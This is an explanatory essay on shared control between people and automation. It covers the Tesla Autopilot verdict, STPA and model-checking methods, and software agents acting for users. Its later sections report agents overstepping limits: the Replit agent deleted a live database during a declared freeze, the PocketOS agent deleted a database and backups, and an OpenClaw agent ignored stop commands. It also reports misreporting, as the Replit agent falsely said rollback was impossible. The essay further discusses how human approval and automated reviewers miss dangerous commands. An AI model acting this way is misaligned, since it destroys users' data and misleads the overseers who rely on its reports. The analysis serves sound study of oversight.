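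A civil court can divide responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

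In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the award included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two of them. More than four-fifths of the total was punitive, so its size is a poor measure of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo.

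Tesla said McGee was entirely to blame. After the verdict, it said his foot had been on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's claims about it had misled him. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million and that it asked the judge for a new trial or a smaller award. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

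Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026, Benavides's estate and Angulo told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the verdict stands, it will show that a carmaker can owe damages even when the driver admits to being distracted, though another jury could divide the responsibility differently.

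### The case for holding operators responsible

Business groups have supported Tesla's appeal. An association of manufacturers argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce said the verdict could discourage new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*).

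These groups have an interest in the outcome, but there are good reasons to still hold drivers responsible. A driver can easily leave a dropped phone on the floor, and only the driver can make that choice. If drivers expected the carmaker to take all the blame, some would take more risks. Safety specialists who oppose blaming people for honest mistakes usually make an exception for recklessness, and driving drunk is reckless whether or not the car is steering.

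The argument is weaker when the operator did not know about a limit or could not act. On an icy day in 1996, the operator of a Washington metro train asked permission to turn off its automatic speed control. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues report that the request was denied. The train entered the station too fast and hit a stationary train. The operator had seen the danger but had no authority to turn off the control, so holding the operator responsible for the speed would make no sense. McGee, by contrast, could have looked up and braked at any time.

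Most drivers of partly automated cars are somewhere between these two cases. They can take control, but the system encourages them to stop watching and may not reveal its limits. Responsibility can be shared without excusing anyone, because a driver's carelessness does not make a misleading design safer. The Miami jury's division of responsibility follows this principle, even if its percentages are open to dispute.

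### Asking how a command could become unsafe

Designers would rather find these problems before anyone is hurt. The usual methods ask how each part might break, so they can miss an accident in which every part works. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the commands that people and machines give. It has four steps:

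1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. For a ship, these might be loss of life and sailing too close to a reef.
2. Draw who or what controls the ship, with the commands going out and the information coming back. Here, the officer and the autopilot can both command the thrusters.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe command, or stop a correct one from taking effect.

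Take the command "turn to starboard" on a ship with a steering lever and a switch for the autopilot. The lever does nothing while the autopilot is on. In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the ship needs it | The officer keeps heading towards a reef |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The officer turns towards a ship on the starboard side |
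| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer moves the lever before switching off the autopilot |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The officer straightens the ship before it has cleared the reef |

In the fourth step, analysts ask why an officer might move the lever before switching off the autopilot. The officer may have forgotten selecting it, or a colleague may have selected it from another console. The light that shows the mode may be out of sight. Each explanation suggests a requirement, such as placing the light beside the lever.

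The analyst also has to consider correct commands that have no effect. The lever appears to do nothing both when a thruster is broken and when the autopilot is on, so the design has to show the officer which is the cause. The analyst asks the same four questions about the autopilot's own command, "hold this heading", including whether the autopilot should keep holding a heading while an officer is ordering a turn.

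This example is easy to work out after *Manawanui*. On a new design, the method depends on the analyst drawing the right diagram. If nobody knows that a second console can switch on the autopilot, the diagram will leave it out and the analysis will miss it. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a long list of unsafe commands does not show which ones to address first.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to look for inaccurate beliefs about what the automation is doing. It applies the method to the Boeing 777 autopilot to show how an analyst can find poor feedback and prevent mode confusion. Investigators of the Asiana accident, which involved a 777, had already exposed serious mode problems on that type, so the example shows how to use the method but does not test whether it would have predicted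 those problems.

### Searching for surprises by computer

An analyst using STPA has to think of the sequence of events that leads to trouble, whereas a program called a *model checker* can search for it. The analyst describes a machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. The program then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks a stated rule.

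John Rushby of the research institute SRI International applied this to automation surprises. He described the machine in one model and the operator's simpler idea of it in another, and had the program look for a sequence after which the two disagreed. For the ship, suppose the officer remembers every mode change made at their own console but does not know about changes made at a second one. There are four combinations:

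| Actual mode | Mode the officer believes | Effect of moving the lever | How the ship can get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | The ship turns, as expected | Starting state |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Nothing happens, as expected | The officer switches on the autopilot |
| Autopilot | Manual | Nothing happens, but the officer expects a turn | From the first row, a colleague switches on the autopilot |
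| Manual | Autopilot | The ship turns, but the officer expects nothing | From the second row, a colleague switches off the autopilot |

The program would report the third row after a single step. The designer might add a mode light at the officer's console and change the model so that the officer's belief follows the light, which would make the last two rows unreachable.

A person can check four combinations of settings by hand, but a machine with 20 on/off settings has more than a million. A computer can check them all, including the unlikely ones.

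In a 2002 paper, Rushby tested the idea on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Its pilots set an altitude at which the aircraft should level off. Near that altitude, the autopilot changed to a "capture" mode and cancelled the instruction to level off. If a pilot then adjusted the rate of climb, the autopilot left capture mode and climbed through the chosen altitude. A pilot who thought the instruction was still active would have been surprised. The program found this sequence by comparing the two models, but Everett Palmer of NASA had already described the surprise in 1995.

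Also in 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used a similar comparison to check whether an interface and its manual give users enough information for their task. A manual may leave out details of the machine that users don't need, but it fails if two states look the same to the user and respond to the same command differently in ways that matter. They applied this test to an airliner's autopilot and found cases where pilots did not have enough information to predict what it would do.

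### How far to trust a prediction

A model checker's proof that there are no surprises applies to the real system only if the model's assumptions are true. In the ship example, adding the light solves the problem because the officer in the model always notices it, but the airline pilots in Mumaw's eye-tracking study often failed to notice such displays. The officer in the model also never forgets. To find the failure on *Manawanui*, the analyst would have to add forgetting as an event, and would then find that almost any mode can cause a surprise.

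The model of the machine used in a computer search may also be wrong. A model based on the manual of the BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues examined would have shown the lights in the steering wheel as on whenever the assistance was on. The researchers had to drive the car to discover that the lights usually stayed off.

There is some evidence that STPA finds more causes than older methods. In the method's 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas wrote that in comparisons STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and more. They also wrote that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. This would be a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer, but the claim comes from people who promote the method.

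Studies of past accidents are weaker evidence. In 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, China, killing 40 people. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues list analyses of that collision by several rival methods, including the accident model on which STPA is based. The analysts knew how the accident had happened before they began, so their explanations do not show that any of the methods would have predicted it.

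Finding more possible problems does not always make a method better either, because a method that lists hundreds will probably include the one that later causes an accident. To compare methods fairly, researchers could apply each to a new car before it goes on sale, limit the number of predictions, and seal the lists. After a few years, they could check which predicted confusions had occurred on the road, and which others had occurred that were not on any list. They would need to know what mode each car was in and what its driver tried to do, but US carmakers do not have to record either.

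## Do the same failures occur with software agents that act for people?

People also share control with *software agents*, programs built around a language model that use tools, files and accounts on a person's behalf. If someone asks an agent to tidy up a project, it can read the files, run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. A chatbot can suggest the same commands, but the person has to run them.

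Authority can pass between user and agent at four points:

- *Delegation*: the user describes a task, often in a sentence or two.
- *Approval*: the agent stops and asks whether it may take a particular action.
- *Interruption*: the user stops or redirects the agent while it is working.
- *Report*: the agent describes what it has done, and the user decides whether to accept it.

The time between these points varies widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, typically worked for about 45 seconds before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

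### Twelve kinds of failure

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases for agent products and related terms, then removed duplicates and cases with no agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and people. Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups more than sixteen times and ended with 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap.

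| When | What goes wrong | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| | The user cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | The user cannot easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
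| After an error | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| | The problem is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | Permissions given for one purpose carry over to others | 44 | 28 |
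| | The user comes to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

In the 242 "high autonomy" incidents, the agent took the lead, while the user only delegated, approved or watched. The other 453 incidents include many ordinary chatbots and voice assistants, so the last column is the better guide to agents. It includes the fatal 2016 Tesla crash at Williston, which Wang and colleagues classify as dependence on the system.

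Several rows match failures in vehicles, such as returning control to the person too late. The largest high-autonomy group has no close match in vehicles. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Lane centring only steers the car, so it cannot take an unrequested action of this kind.

These counts come from what journalists and others reported, so they cannot measure how common each failure is. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records the search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. But those 23 fit the existing categories.

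### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces the story from his blog post of 12 July. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

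Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that he also told it to show him every proposed change first. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into the conversation is only one more instruction for the agent to weigh against the others. To a user, though, a freeze sounds like a mode in which the agent cannot make changes. Lemkin relied on a block that did not exist, the opposite of the problem on *Manawanui*, where the officer did not know that the autopilot was blocking his steering commands.

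The agent then caused a second problem by reporting that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. He eventually tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the software engineer Vanlightly. If he had relied on the agent's statement, he could have lost the data permanently.

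The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin found the deletion before the agent admitted it, although Wang and colleagues describe the agent as having reported itself. When he then asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", its confession used nearly the same words. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a model's fluent explanation may not identify the real reason for its decision. Lemkin's posts and screenshots are good evidence of his exchange with the agent but weak evidence of why it ran the command.

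### Regretting a task that went well

A user can also object to an action that the agent carried out competently. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this *delegation regret*. It differs from automation surprise because the user understands what the machine did but would not have authorised it.

They gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, including these three:

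| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still expected the agent to wait for a review. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

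Pochampally and colleagues conclude that an action's irreversibility and its visibility to other people seem to matter more than the stakes. They labelled the assignment check high-stakes and irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent did something irreversible. The students also rated the email task the least successful, so poor writing may explain part of their discomfort. The tasks always came in the same order, and no scale measured regret directly.

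The study supports the narrower conclusion that people can ask for an action and still want to see it before it becomes final. This is sensible, because someone who asks for an email does not yet know what it will contain.

### Do people read what they approve?

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

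A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline resembles what happens with repeated alarms. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the result. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own database.

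The prompts themselves may be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the harmful instructions inside it. Unlike an alarm, which signals that something is wrong, a routine approval prompt looks the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous.

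Experienced users rely less on approval and more on interruption. In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of those sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of its turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. In about a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections.

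Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But the rise may also be partly because users who have turned off the prompts can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Monitoring is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly.

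### How far does the comparison with vehicles hold?

Unclear permissions cause much the same trouble as unclear modes. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent used an access key that the company PocketOS had for managing internet domains. The key also allowed deletion, which its stated purpose did not suggest, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. Even when permissions are clear, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respect all of them and still do more than the task required. If the user refuses one action, the agent may also look for another way to reach the same goal, which is helpful only if the user objected to the method and not the goal.

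Unlike a car on a motorway, a software agent can usually wait safely, but this helps only if it waits before acting. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. Drivers in experiments took over in less than three seconds on average, but they had a warning. Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. When an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's emails, her repeated commands to stop had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

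Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, unlike a collision. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's own model classified them without seeing the full sequence of each agent's work. Whether an action can be undone also depends on what else the agent destroys. A Google agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files erased a whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

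The biggest difference is that nobody can list everything an agent might do. A model checker can try every combination of an autopilot's modes, but an agent turns open-ended requests into commands that its designers never wrote. When someone at Anthropic said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Designers can more easily list the data and tools an agent can reach. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If an agent's access key doesn't allow it to delete a database, the agent cannot use that key to do so, however it interprets a request.

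### Asking less often, about things people can judge

A designer could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions were irreversible, it would ask for approval about four times in 500 actions. The software would first have to recognise those four, and the erased drive shows that an irreversible action can be hard to spot in an ordinary cleanup job.

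Users may also pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than when they are asked to approve single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may have been judging whether a plan was good rather than whether it was safe, but they evidently did not approve plans by habit.

The timing of checks also matters, because an early check can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which confirmation at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. The experiment does not show that people would stop a destructive action.

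Some harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer file and to send an email, but not to email the file to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that link the current request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequence. Mirsky and colleagues add that asking a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin may have had the same problem.

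Anthropic has instead handed most routine approvals to another program. In the test with 1,053 testers, this automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It has been the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans since August 2026. Willison agrees that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but notes that 11 per cent of the commands would still have got through and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That would make sense if people check a few important requests more carefully than hundreds of routine ones, but the test did not examine whether they do.

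Some mistakes will get past any reviewer, so people also need a way to undo them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions as well as its changes to code. It also found that only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. The platform should provide the list of checkpoints independently of the agent. With such a list, Lemkin could have seen that a rollback was available, whatever the agent had written about it.
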